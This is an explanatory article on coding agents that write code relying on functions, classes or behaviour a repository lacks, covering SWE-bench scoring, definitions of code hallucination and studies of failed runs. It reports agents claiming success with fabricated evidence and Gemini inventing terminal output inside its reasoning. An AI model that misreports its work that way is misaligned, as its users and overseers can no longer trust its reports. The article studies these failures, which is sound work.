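# When Coding Agents Write Plausible Code That Does Not Fit the Repository

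## What coding agents do and what counts as fabricated code

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by repeatedly issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and add features in a repository, which stores a project's files and the record of changes to them. The agent starts from an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Some patches fail because they call a function, open a file or rely on a behaviour that the project does not have, although the code reads well and might run in a different project. Researchers often call such code a hallucination, but they disagree about how much the word covers.

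### The loop and what the agent sees

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes the pattern a run follows in one of the first agents of this kind. The harness, which is the program around the model, starts the run by giving the model the text of the issue, instructions and a list of commands. At each step the model writes a short piece of reasoning and one command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to what the model reads at the next step. The model can search for file names and strings, open a file, scroll through it, replace a range of lines, and run tests and ordinary Linux programs. At the end the harness turns the difference between the old code and the new into a patch. The full record of the model's reasoning, its commands and their output is called the trajectory.

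A model cannot take in a whole project at once. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of repair tasks from Python projects, whose codebases average about 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The SWE-agent harness shows the model at most 100 lines of a file at a time, with a count of the lines above and below. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the harness shows none of them and suggests a narrower search. It keeps the last five outputs in full and collapses each older one to a single line, so the model may no longer see a function it read early in the run when it writes a call to that function. The harness also checks every edit with a linter, a tool that finds errors such as bad syntax, and discards edits that introduce such errors.

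Yang and colleagues chose these limits by trial. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of a 300-task subset of the benchmark when the viewer showed 100 lines, and 12.7% when it showed whole files. Keeping every earlier output in full gave 15.0%. The harm from irrelevant text apparently outweighed the benefit of seeing more code. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and newer models may work better with whole files. But some limit remains with projects of this size, and agents regularly edit files they have read only in part.

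The loop at least lets an agent look for information it lacks. In the first experiments on the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues gave the models no commands to run. A keyword search chose some files, and the model wrote its patch in a single pass. In almost half of the tasks, the search found none of the files that the developers had edited, even when it could pass on 27,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the full benchmark this way and 12.47% with SWE-agent.

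### How SWE-bench builds and scores a task

Many studies of coding agents take their tasks from SWE-bench or from benchmarks built the same way. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project's maintainers had merged (accepted) and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which left about 11,400 candidates. For each candidate they ran the tests twice, first with only the new tests added to the old code and then with the developers' fix as well. They dropped candidates that failed to install or run and kept the rest only if the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

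Each task gives the agent the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix. The benchmark withholds the reference patch, which is the change the developers made, and the tests that came with it. Reference patches are mostly small, averaging 33 changed lines in 1.7 files.

To score a patch, the benchmark resets the repository to the snapshot, installs it, adds the held-back tests, applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. A typical task has about 51 pass-to-pass tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, with no partial credit, and a patch that cannot be applied scores zero.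 The benchmark does not compare the agent's code with the reference patch, so an agent can solve the problem differently from the developers and still score.

Under this method, if the developers' fix added a new function and their tests import it, an agent that gave the same function a different name will fail. Jimenez and colleagues therefore removed tasks whose test logs from before the fix contained an ImportError or AttributeError, the errors Python raises when code refers to a name that does not exist. Some tasks of this type remained.

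SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for quality in 2024, no longer counts as a measure of frontier ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions in training, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the benchmark as saturated, with a top score of 97%. Newer benchmarks still use its design. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors for Java and other languages, for issues that contain images and for longer tasks. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, keeps the rule that new tests must pass and existing behaviour must not break.

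A score on any of these benchmarks depends on both the model and the harness. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites results for GPT-4o of 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with another harness, Agentless. Counts of particular errors also depend on the harness, because it determines how much of the project the model has read when it writes a line.

### One function, four cases

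Fabricated code relies on a file, name, signature (the list of arguments a function accepts) or behaviour that the agent never observed and that the repository does not have. Repository-inconsistent code is a wider category that includes any code that contradicts what the repository contains, whether the model invented the detail or reproduced it from another version of the project. In an ordinary bug, every reference is correct but the logic is wrong or incomplete.

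An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a project, now at version 3, keeps its user accounts in this file:

```python
class Store:
    def find(self, key, default=None):
        """Return the record saved under key, or default."""
        return self.records.get(key, default)

def clean_email(text):
    """Strip spaces and lower the case; keys have this form."""
    return text.strip().lower()
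```

An issue asks for a function that takes an email address and returns the user's record if the account is active, and `None` otherwise. A correct answer takes two lines:

```python
def active_user(store: Store, email: str):
    user = store.find(clean_email(email))
    return user if user and user.active else None
```

Each row below changes one of those two lines and leaves the other as it is.

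| What the agent writes | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| `user = store.find_by_email(email)` | Python raises an AttributeError. No version of `Store` ever had this method. | Fabricated code |
| `user = store.find(clean_email(email), strict=False)` | Python raises a TypeError. Version 2 accepted `strict`; version 3 does not. | Repository-inconsistent code, remembered from an older version |
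| `return user` | The code runs, but it also returns closed accounts. | Ordinary bug |
| `user = store.find(email.strip().lower())` | The result is correct. The line repeats what `clean_email` already does. | Working code that ignores an existing helper |

Neither `strict` nor `find_by_email` matches version 3, so the patch alone does not show that the model remembered the first and invented the second. Searching the project's history would help distinguish the two cases, since `strict` appears there and `find_by_email` does not. Some doubt can remain, because a model may guess a name that happens to have existed once.

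The repeated helper contradicts nothing in the repository and passes every test, so it belongs to none of the three classes. It causes harm later if someone changes the rule in `clean_email` and `active_user` keeps using the old one. Jimenez and colleagues noticed this pattern when they read 11 patches by Claude 2 and SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for the task. The models tended to write basic Python without using the rest of the codebase. Eleven patches by 2023 models are weak evidence of how common the pattern is, but they show that it occurs in real projects.

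### Published definitions of code hallucination

The broadest of the published schemes sort errors by what the code conflicts with. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, had six models write functions for 230 tasks from real Python repositories, and then labelled the results by hand. They arrived at three groups:

- **Conflicts with the requirement.** The code does not do what the task asks, as when one model ignored an instruction to handle a time zone. The group also takes in insecure or slow code, poor style and "code smells" such as overly complex functions.
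- **Conflicts with facts.** The code misuses public knowledge about a domain, a library or a programming interface. One model called Python's `datetime.timedelta` with the argument `year`, which does not exist.
- **Conflicts with the project's context.** The code does not match this particular project. One model called `generate_default_schema()` in a project whose function has the name `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. Wrong file paths and missing packages belong here too.

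Only some of what Zhang and colleagues labelled is fabrication. Requirement conflicts were the largest group, at 43.53% of the total, and most of them are what a programmer would call ordinary bugs. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) defines hallucination just as broadly, and includes code that multiplies where the task asks for a sum. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best known of which was GPT-3.5, also wrote each function without commands for searching the project, whereas an agent that writes a wrong name could usually have looked it up.

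In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) define hallucinated code more narrowly, as code that looks plausible but relies on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements". They distinguish it from mistakes such as `pritn("Hello")`. Their example of a hallucination is a confident call to `calculateSquareRoot()` in a library that has no such function. Their comparison of the two categories lists wrong logic as a mistake, but their taxonomy, which builds on earlier ones, counts faulty logic flow and failure to meet the functional requirement as hallucinations. A logic error can therefore count as either, depending on which part of the review is applied. The model's confidence doesn't settle the question, because a patch doesn't show how sure the model was, and Gao and colleagues warn that a model can assign high probability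 to false output.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition based on libraries, in which hallucinated code is code that would work if the made-up functions or arguments in it were real. This definition covers missing libraries, functions and parameters, and data of a type that the library does not accept. It excludes syntax errors and faulty logic. The paper contrasts it with a definition by Tian and colleagues, which includes any plausible code that cannot run or does not meet the requirement.

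Of the published definitions, the library-based one is closest to the definition of fabricated code above, which uses the repository instead of the library. A researcher can apply it to a program without guessing at the model's internal state. In practice, Miranda-Pena and colleagues count Python errors of four types, which cover missing attributes, failed imports, missing modules and wrong types. This measure is convenient but rough, because a TypeError can also come from an ordinary bug, such as adding a number to `None`.

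Applied to the four versions of `active_user`, the definitions give these answers:

| Case | Conflict with requirement, facts or project | Reliance on fabricated elements | Imagined library features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method that never existed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argument from an older version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing check for closed accounts | Yes | Yes in the taxonomy, no in the comparison with mistakes | No |
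| Repeated helper | Only as a code smell | Unclear | No |

The definitions of hallucinated code all include wrong references, but only some include faulty logic, so two studies can report very different hallucination rates for the same set of patches.

### Why the boundary matters

Suppose one of the held-back tests looks up a closed account and expects `None`. The version with `find_by_email`, the version with `strict`, and the version without the check all fail it. SWE-bench would record all three as unresolved, but they need different fixes.

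Searching the repository is enough to find the two wrong references. A static checker, a tool that examines code without running it, can do this automatically by comparing `find_by_email` and `strict` with the definition of `Store`. It can report both here because the function declares that `store` is a `Store`. Python does not require that declaration, and without it the checker may have nothing to compare the call with. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that static tools detected between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark. An agent that runs its own code may also find the mistake, because the error message includes the name of the missing method.

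None of this helps detect the missing check for closed accounts, because every name in that version exists and the code runs without errors. To find the fault, someone has to write a test that uses a closed account or read the function alongside the issue.

Invented behaviour is harder to classify. Suppose the agent writes `store.find(email)` because it assumes that `find` normalises the address. The method exists, the call is valid and no error appears, but the call returns `None` if the user types a capital letter. This is fabricated code by the definition above if the agent never opened `find` and made up what it does. If the agent had read `find` and then forgotten to normalise the address, the same line would be an ordinary bug. Only the trajectory can show which occurred, because the patch is the same in both cases.

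## How an unread part of a file becomes an invented class

Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, has published a case study that follows an invented class from the first wrong guess to the failed patch. The company ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, all models from 2025, on a version of SWE-bench that gives models only a command line. Professional programmers then read every failed run. The case study describes one of Gemini's runs in detail. The terminal showed Gemini only part of a file, and Gemini ended up changing 693 lines without fixing the issue.

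### The astropy run

The task comes from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Its `Table.write()` function can save a table as a web page and accepts a `formats` argument that sets how the numbers in each column appear, for example in scientific notation. The function ignored this argument for web pages and printed every number at full precision. The developers fixed the bug by adding two lines to the `write` method in `html.py`. The first, `self.data.cols = cols`, passes the columns to the object that handles the data. The second, `self.data._set_col_formats()`, applies the formats to them.

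Gemini interpreted the issue correctly, listed the right directory, and printed the right file, `html.py`, with `cat`. The file was too long for the harness, so the terminal returned only the beginning and end, with a warning that a large part of the middle was missing. The output included some of the relevant code, but not the lines that name the class and method it belongs to.

In its next message, Gemini claimed to have reviewed the file. It named the class and the `write` method correctly, except for capitalization. It also said the class inherits methods from `core.BaseWriter`, a more general class in `core.py`, but the project has no `BaseWriter`.

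Over the next few turns, Gemini gave the `BaseWriter` class a method, `_get_col_str_iters`, that seemed to handle formats. It later wrote out the method's body, including a description of its purpose and a call to `self.data.get_str_vals(col)`. When Gemini tried to read `core.py`, where the class should have been, the terminal again cut the output, leaving out all the relevant code, and Gemini missed this gap too.

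Gemini based its diagnosis on the invented method. It reasoned that `_get_col_str_iters` applied the formats by calling `get_str_vals`, and that the bug occurred because `write` never called `_get_col_str_iters`. So it decided to replace `col.info.iter_str_vals()` in `html.py` with `self.data.get_str_vals(col)`.

To make this change, Gemini needed a line number. Instead of running a command to find it, the model wrote commands into its own reasoning and made up the terminal's replies. Within a single block of reasoning, it placed the line at 365, then 364, and finally 362, but the line was at 440. After an error, it ran a real search, found the right block of code, corrected the number and kept the fix.

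The test script then failed with a TypeError because `get_str_vals()` takes one argument and had received two. Python counts the object itself as an argument, so the method does not accept a column. This contradicted the method body Gemini had written. Gemini suggested that other code might have replaced `get_str_vals` while the program was running, or that `self.data` was not the object it expected. It also made up another terminal listing. The error message had pointed to a statement on line 440, but in the invented listing that line was blank and the statement was on line 438.

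Gemini spent 22 turns on such repairs. Several of its edits broke the file's indentation, which is an error in Python, and it repeatedly wrote that the logic of the fix was sound and only the editing had gone wrong. It gave up after 39 turns with the same explanation.

### Which parts were read, remembered or guessed

Surge AI distinguishes between what a model has seen in the run, what it remembers from training and what it has guessed. Only one part of Gemini's proposal came from code it had seen.

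| Part of the proposal | Likely origin | In the repository |
|---|---|---|
| `col.info.iter_str_vals()`, the code to replace | Read in `html.py` | Exists |
| The HTML class and its `write` method | Remembered | Exist |
| `core.BaseWriter` | Guessed | Does not exist |
| `_get_col_str_iters` and its body | Guessed | Does not exist |
| `self.data.get_str_vals(col)` | Name probably remembered, argument and behaviour guessed | Exists, but takes no column and works differently |
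| Line 362 | Guessed, from invented terminal output | The code is at line 440 |

The entries marked as remembered are inferences. Astropy is a well-known public project, and models seem to benefit from familiarity with a repository. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that disguising the repositories lowered the share of tasks solved by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. But a model could also guess from the filename `html.py` that the file contains a class named HTML.

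The line that Gemini tried to insert does not mention `BaseWriter`. It calls a method that exists, so a search for unknown names in the patch would not flag it. The only trace of the invented class is a wrong assumption about what `get_str_vals` accepts and does.

Running the code exposed the mistake by raising a TypeError that contained the method's name and an accurate description of the problem. Gemini used the error to adjust a detail but did not change its diagnosis, so in this run detecting the fabrication was not enough to correct it.

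### How the other two models handled the same task

Claude Sonnet 4 also assumed inheritance relationships that the project does not have. When its code failed, it checked its assumptions against the repository's source and eventually found the correct fix. GPT-5 noticed that the output was incomplete, read the missing part before writing any code and solved the task on its first attempt.

The truncated output did not make the failure inevitable. GPT-5 avoided it by reading the rest of the file, and Claude recovered by rereading after an error. Surge AI doesn't object to guessing, but suggests that Gemini should have treated `BaseWriter` as a guess and searched for the class, which would have turned up nothing.

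This evidence comes from one run per model on a single task, which Surge AI chose because it was revealing and describes as extreme. Its programmers read every failed run, but the company published no count of how many followed the same pattern. It printed excerpts from Gemini's run and only summarised the other two. It also has a commercial interest in its argument that better training can teach models to handle missing information. Newer models may behave differently, and estimating what share of failures begin with a false premise would take a much larger sample.

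### How much of the relevant code agents find

Gemini found the right file but missed an important part of it. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how much of the relevant code agents find, but their figures differ widely because they count different things.

In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the code relevant to an issue without writing a patch. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues of 2024.) Each agent returned a ranked list of five regions, each consisting of a file name and a range of lines. The 848 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, and cover 203 repositories in ten programming languages.

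To decide which lines were relevant, the team collected at least two successful runs for each task by strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and kept the lines that all of those runs had read. If one run read lines 40 to 80 of a file and another read lines 60 to 100, the team kept lines 60 to 80. A language model then added some code that seemed essential but that only some runs had read, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The final reference averages 1,578 lines across 4.3 files per task.

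Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a better list leads to better repairs. On 150 tasks, they hid all code outside the list and had the same agent write every patch from what remained. The table gives the results for five general coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and AweAgent), a specialised search system called CoSIL, and ordinary keyword search. The five agents and CoSIL all used GPT-5.4 to search.

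| Source of the list | Relevant files found | Relevant lines covered | Tasks resolved from the list alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general coding agents | 64–68% | 14–19% | 41–50% |
| CoSIL | 54% | 79% | 59% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 8% | 2% | 13% |
| The reference itself | 92% | 95% | 60% |

The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* overstated the finding when it reported that general agents cover only 14 to 19 percent "of the lines that actually matter". The figure measures only a list of five regions, and an agent may have opened far more code while searching. The reference also consists mostly of lines that successful runs happened to read, not necessarily ones they needed. The reference regions average more than 300 lines, so an agent that named only the decisive function in a long file would get a low score.

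The repair test supports a milder reading. The general agents' lists contained less than a fifth of the reference lines but still led to 41–50% of tasks being resolved, compared with 60% for the full reference. Much of the missing code was apparently unnecessary, although omitting the rest lowered the resolution rate by 9 to 18 percentage points.

In another experiment, the team removed some of the reference regions. On the easier tasks, the repair agent did poorly when it saw up to half of the regions, then improved sharply between half and three-quarters. A correct fix seems to depend on seeing several pieces of code together. The general agents' lists touched about half of the regions, which may help explain why they did better than expected from their line coverage. Adding irrelevant code did little harm once the agent could see three-quarters of the regions. On harder tasks, the amount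 of visible code made much less difference.

On the easier tasks, the repair agent solved fewer issues when it saw a quarter of the relevant regions than when it saw none. This drop did not appear on the harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that the model may have answered from memory when it had no code to look at, and that a small fragment pushed it to reconcile its answer with incomplete evidence.

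*ContextBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring what agents read, because it records the code that an agent opens during a normal repair run. Its 1,136 tasks come from 66 repositories in eight languages, and the selection favoured difficult tasks that few agents had solved or that needed changes in scattered parts of a project. Human developers marked the relevant code by starting from the reference patch and tracing the functions, classes and data it depends on. GPT-5 then made several attempts to solve each task from the marked code alone. If any attempt passed the tests, a second developer removed unnecessary code. If none did, other developers marked the code again. The final marked code averages about 460 lines per task, less than a third of the SWE-Explore reference.

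With GPT-5 as the model, five agents opened 61–73% of the relevant files and 46–61% of the relevant lines on a 500-task subset. Even by this more generous measure, the agents left at least 39% of the relevant lines unread on average. Only 20–32% of the lines they read were among those the developers had marked as relevant. The simplest agent, mini-SWE-agent, covered the largest share of relevant lines, so elaborate search features brought no clear benefit.

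According to *ContextBench*, agents also often opened relevant code and then failed to keep or use it when they wrote the patch.

Both benchmarks show that agents regularly work from an incomplete view of the relevant code. Neither benchmark included a check for invented names or behaviour in the resulting patches, so their results don't measure how often an agent guesses at code it hasn't seen, as Gemini did.

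### What the harness changes

How much an agent reads depends partly on its tools. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose parts they could switch on and off. In one setting, the model had a command line and dedicated tools to list, search, read and edit files. In the other, called bash-only, it had only the command line. They tested both settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and with Mistral Medium 3.5.

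A language model acting as a judge labeled each unresolved run with the earliest stage that had gone wrong. The stages were finding the file, finding the lines, writing the patch and verifying it. Three people checked 50 of these labels between them, and their agreement with the judge ranged from 87.5% to 100%. The last four columns of the table below give the share of unresolved runs that failed at each stage.

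| Model | Setting | Unresolved runs | File | Lines | Patch | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | Tools | 374 | 56.3% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| | Bash-only | 449 | 76.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 0.9% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | Tools | 280 | 44.3% | 8.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| | Bash-only | 288 | 42.9% | 11.1% | 40.1% | 5.9% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Tools | 171 | 16.4% | 11.7% | 64.9% | 7.0% |
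| | Bash-only | 153 | 20.5% | 14.6% | 57.0% | 7.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Tools | 157 | 16.0% | 16.7% | 60.3% | 7.1% |
| | Bash-only | 273 | 41.4% | 9.2% | 45.4% | 4.0% |

Among the stronger models, Mistral changed the most. When it had only bash instead of dedicated tools, the share of its unresolved runs that failed to find the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%, or from about 25 runs to about 113. This increase accounts for most of its 116 additional failures. However, 32.8% of all its bash-only runs ended without editing any file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with the tools, so many of the additional failures produced no code at all.

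*RepoNav* (2026) suggests that a command line might make searching harder because the agent has to work out a project's structure from the output of its commands. This is a particular problem when the agent has found the right file and must choose between several functions in it. But the largest Nemotron model did better with the command line alone, resolving 69.4% of tasks compared with 65.8%, at about half the cost. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to combine several operations in one command.

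Much as Gemini relied on a class that did not exist, the smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools that the bash-only harness did not offer. It had learned to call tools of that kind in training. On Terminal-Bench, a separate benchmark of command-line tasks, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such calls.

These comparisons cannot show which part of the interface made the difference. The dedicated tools came with their own instructions, a rule about reading files before editing them, and an automatic check after each edit. The bash-only setting removed all of these together. The team also ran each task only once per setting.

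The rule about reading bears most directly on the astropy case. The editing tool rejects a change to an existing file unless the agent has first read the whole file. This could have forced Gemini to look at the rest of `html.py`, but not at `core.py`, where it had placed the invented class, because the rule covers only the file being edited. An agent can also avoid the rule by editing through the command line. In addition, the harness cuts every tool result at 24,000 characters but, according to its description of the reading tool, counts a read as complete when the request covers the whole file. A long file could apparently pass as fully read when the model had seen only part of it.

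The other safeguards address different parts of Gemini's failure. The editing tool locates code by its exact text, so a model does not need to know the line number to replace it. The automatic check runs a linter, which reports undefined names and would also have caught the broken indentation. Neither safeguard tests whether `get_str_vals` accepts a column.

Like SWE-agent, the harness that Fan and colleagues built can replace old tool output with a short note prompting the model to read the file again. In 64 settings, the model also had a command to restore the original output. No model used it in 36 of those settings, and adding it to a harness that removed old output did not improve results. Removing old output did not measurably lower the share of SWE-bench tasks solved, even with the largest context window, where there was the least need to save space. This may be because the model had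 already read the text once and could easily open the file again.

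## How false assumptions lead to failed runs

In the astropy run, Gemini assumed that a class existed, and all its later repairs depended on that assumption. A July 2026 study examined how such failures develop in a much larger sample. The researchers labelled 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 1,184 of which failed. For each failure, they recorded where the run went wrong, why, and what the agent did next. The most common cause was a false premise, a wrong assumption about the task or environment that the agent acted on without checking.

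The runs cover 89 tasks and 21 combinations of model and harness. The models were GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Devstral, and the harnesses were OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2. Pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%, well below what current models achieve on many coding benchmarks. The researchers began with 3,843 runs and dropped those that timed out or had incomplete records, so the sample leaves out agents that were still stuck when time ran out.

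Claude models drafted the labels, and people checked and finalised every one. Two of four annotators independently labelled each failed run. Their agreement on causes was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). If both annotators started from the same draft, that may account for some of the agreement.

### When a run goes wrong and when it shows

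The annotators marked three points in each failed run. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

| Point in the run | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The step that, in hindsight, determined the failure | 7 |
| Point of no observed recovery | The step from which the annotators judged recovery to be empirically impossible | About 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output that reveals a problem | 16 |

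Measured run by run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step. In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while in 20% the agent had more than ten steps to recover. The medians in the table are about five steps apart because some runs had very long gaps.

A run by GPT-5 with Terminus 2 shows how long an error can stay hidden. The task was to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, GPT-5 ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`. The command left it in the original directory, `/app`, but printed nothing, which GPT-5 took to mean that the command had worked. A successful `cd` normally prints nothing too, so GPT-5 could not tell from the empty output whether it had moved. Running `pwd`, which prints the current directory, would have shown that it had not.

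By step 6, GPT-5 had started building in the wrong directory, which the annotators marked as the point of no recovery. It then wrote page after page without an error until step 23, when it tried to add them to Git and received the message `not a git repository`, 21 steps after the failed `cd`.

GPT-5 could in principle still have copied the pages into the repository at that point, so the label seems to describe what the agent did afterward. A different agent might have recovered from the same position.

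### Testing hindsight labels by restarting runs

All three points depend on the judgement of people who could see how the run ended. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested similar labels by experiment on repository issues from SWE-bench Verified. Using these issues also helps show whether the pattern extends beyond terminal tasks.

The team took failed runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B, restored the exact state after a chosen step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that passed the tests estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). In a failed run V ends at zero, so the losses over all steps add up to the agent's chance of success at the start.

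The method needs tasks that the agent solves in some runs and fails in others. Only 21 of the 150 tasks qualified, and these produced 47 failed runs. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. A human annotator labelled some of the same runs, and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. The team ran as few as 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, so the experiment could have missed small drops.

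In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's prospects declined gradually, with no single step accounting for half of the total loss. A label that names one decisive error oversimplifies such a run. The experiment did not test the labels from the Terminal-Bench runs, which came from different annotators and instructions, but its result is still a reason to treat "step 7" as a rough location.

The experiment supports the finding that failures start early. The largest loss came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. In the four runs the team read closely, the largest loss usually came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. On a task from matplotlib, a plotting library, a file search at step 6 turned the agent towards the wrong class. Of the 32 continuations started before that step, 9 succeeded, while none of the 32 started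 after it did.

### What causes the decisive error

The annotators of the Terminal-Bench runs gave each decisive error one cause.

| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise: acts on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreads command output or an error message | 4.4% |
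| | Continues despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| | Acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Lacks knowledge of the domain, tool or programming interface | 24.0% |
| | Chooses a reasonable strategy but carries it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | An outside obstacle blocks the task | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

An epistemic error is one the agent could have avoided by using information already available to it, whereas a competence error comes from a lack of knowledge or skill. Epistemic errors caused between 44% and 80% of failures in each of the 21 systems, so the result does not come from a single weak model. The share also varied with the harness. With GPT-5, it was 49% in mini-SWE-agent and 63% in Terminus 2.

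In one run, Gemini formed a false assumption from an error message. Its task was to create a shared directory, `/srv/shared`, with particular access rules. Its first command used `sudo`, which runs other commands with administrator rights, and the terminal returned `sudo: not found`. The message means only that `sudo` is not installed, but Gemini wrote that it seemed to lack administrator privileges.

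Gemini then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`. The shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeds, so the second `sudo: not found` implied that `mkdir` had just created the directory. But Gemini concluded that it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared` and moved its work elsewhere. It eventually created the directory under its home folder, applied the access rules there, and ran `getfacl`, which confirmed that the rules were in place but on the wrong directory.

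Each step after the mistake would make sense if Gemini really could not write to `/srv`. It looked for another location, repeated the setup there and verified the rules. The final check could not expose the error because Gemini ran it on the substitute directory. Reasoning from a false premise can therefore be consistent from step to step and still wrong, and a reader who looks only for contradictions between steps will miss the error. Finding it requires comparing the premise with the environment or the result with the original task.

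The model also reads its earlier conclusions each time it chooses a command. In experiments on long tasks, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that past errors in a model's context made later errors more likely, and that prompting the model to verify its work did not fully remove the effect. Hiding older turns helped, but the task did not depend on information from much earlier turns.

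The 30.7% figure does not measure fabricated code, because the false premises in these examples concern the current directory and the agent's permissions, and an agent can act on either without inventing a function. Conversely, a call to a function that does not exist might count as a gap in API knowledge, which the table lists under competence. The label depends on whether the annotators thought the agent could have looked the answer up. In a repository it usually can, so the same invented call might reasonably receive either label.

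### Why some runs recover and others do not

Runs could still succeed after an error, and 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one. Visible error signals appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that responding to errors caused the successes. An agent that gets a clear error message early has an advantage over one whose first warning comes late. But in two experiments with other kinds of task, some agents also had the evidence they needed and did not act on it.

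Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took repair tasks that agents could normally solve and blocked them, for example by making the source files read-only. They used rules for each kind of blockage to determine when an agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help. Across eight models, 98.6% of the runs that needed help reached that point, yet 33.5% continued until they had used up their 80 steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5, because its edit had failed, the files belonged to the system administrator, and the system had refused its request to change their permissions. It still kept retrying the write. Agents in these blocked runs needed to stop, whereas those in the failed Terminal-Bench runs mostly needed a new diagnosis.

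*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) studies diagnosis more directly, although its agents ran scientific experiments to identify a fault in an organism instead of writing code. In 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one experiment that could separate the competing explanations before answering, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. One agent tested its suspected cause in three ways, and every result favoured the true fault. After another 14 experiments, it still named the cause it had first suspected.

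In the Terminal-Bench runs, the researchers also recorded what each agent mainly did after the point of no recovery. They treated every remaining step as wasted.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
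| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Repairing the wrong problem used more resources than any other behaviour. Agents that did this noticed that something was wrong but kept making plausible changes to a part that was not at fault, as Gemini did on the astropy task.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. The researchers suggest limiting how long an agent may continue a repair. But a repair may be long because the problem is hard, so a fixed limit would also stop some agents that were close to an answer. *CodeTracer* (2026) compared results under different step limits, using runs on both repository repairs and terminal tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38.0% of tasks within 40 steps and 41.7% within 100, with no further gain at 150 or more. GPT-5 gained nothing after 40 steps. *CodeTracer* reports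 that agents that committed early to a wrong hypothesis often used the additional steps for redundant searches and trial-and-error edits. The two studies share a benchmark, harnesses and several models, so they are not fully independent evidence.

### Fabricated success

Some agents responded to failure by claiming success. In 26% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the agent claimed results or completion and supported the claim with fabricated evidence. The table above gives a lower share, 15%, because it counts only the main behaviour of each run.

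In fabricated success, unlike fabricated code, the false part is the agent's account of its work. An agent could write the invented call `store.find_by_email(email)` and honestly report that the tests fail. Another could get every reference in its code right but claim to have passed tests that it never ran.

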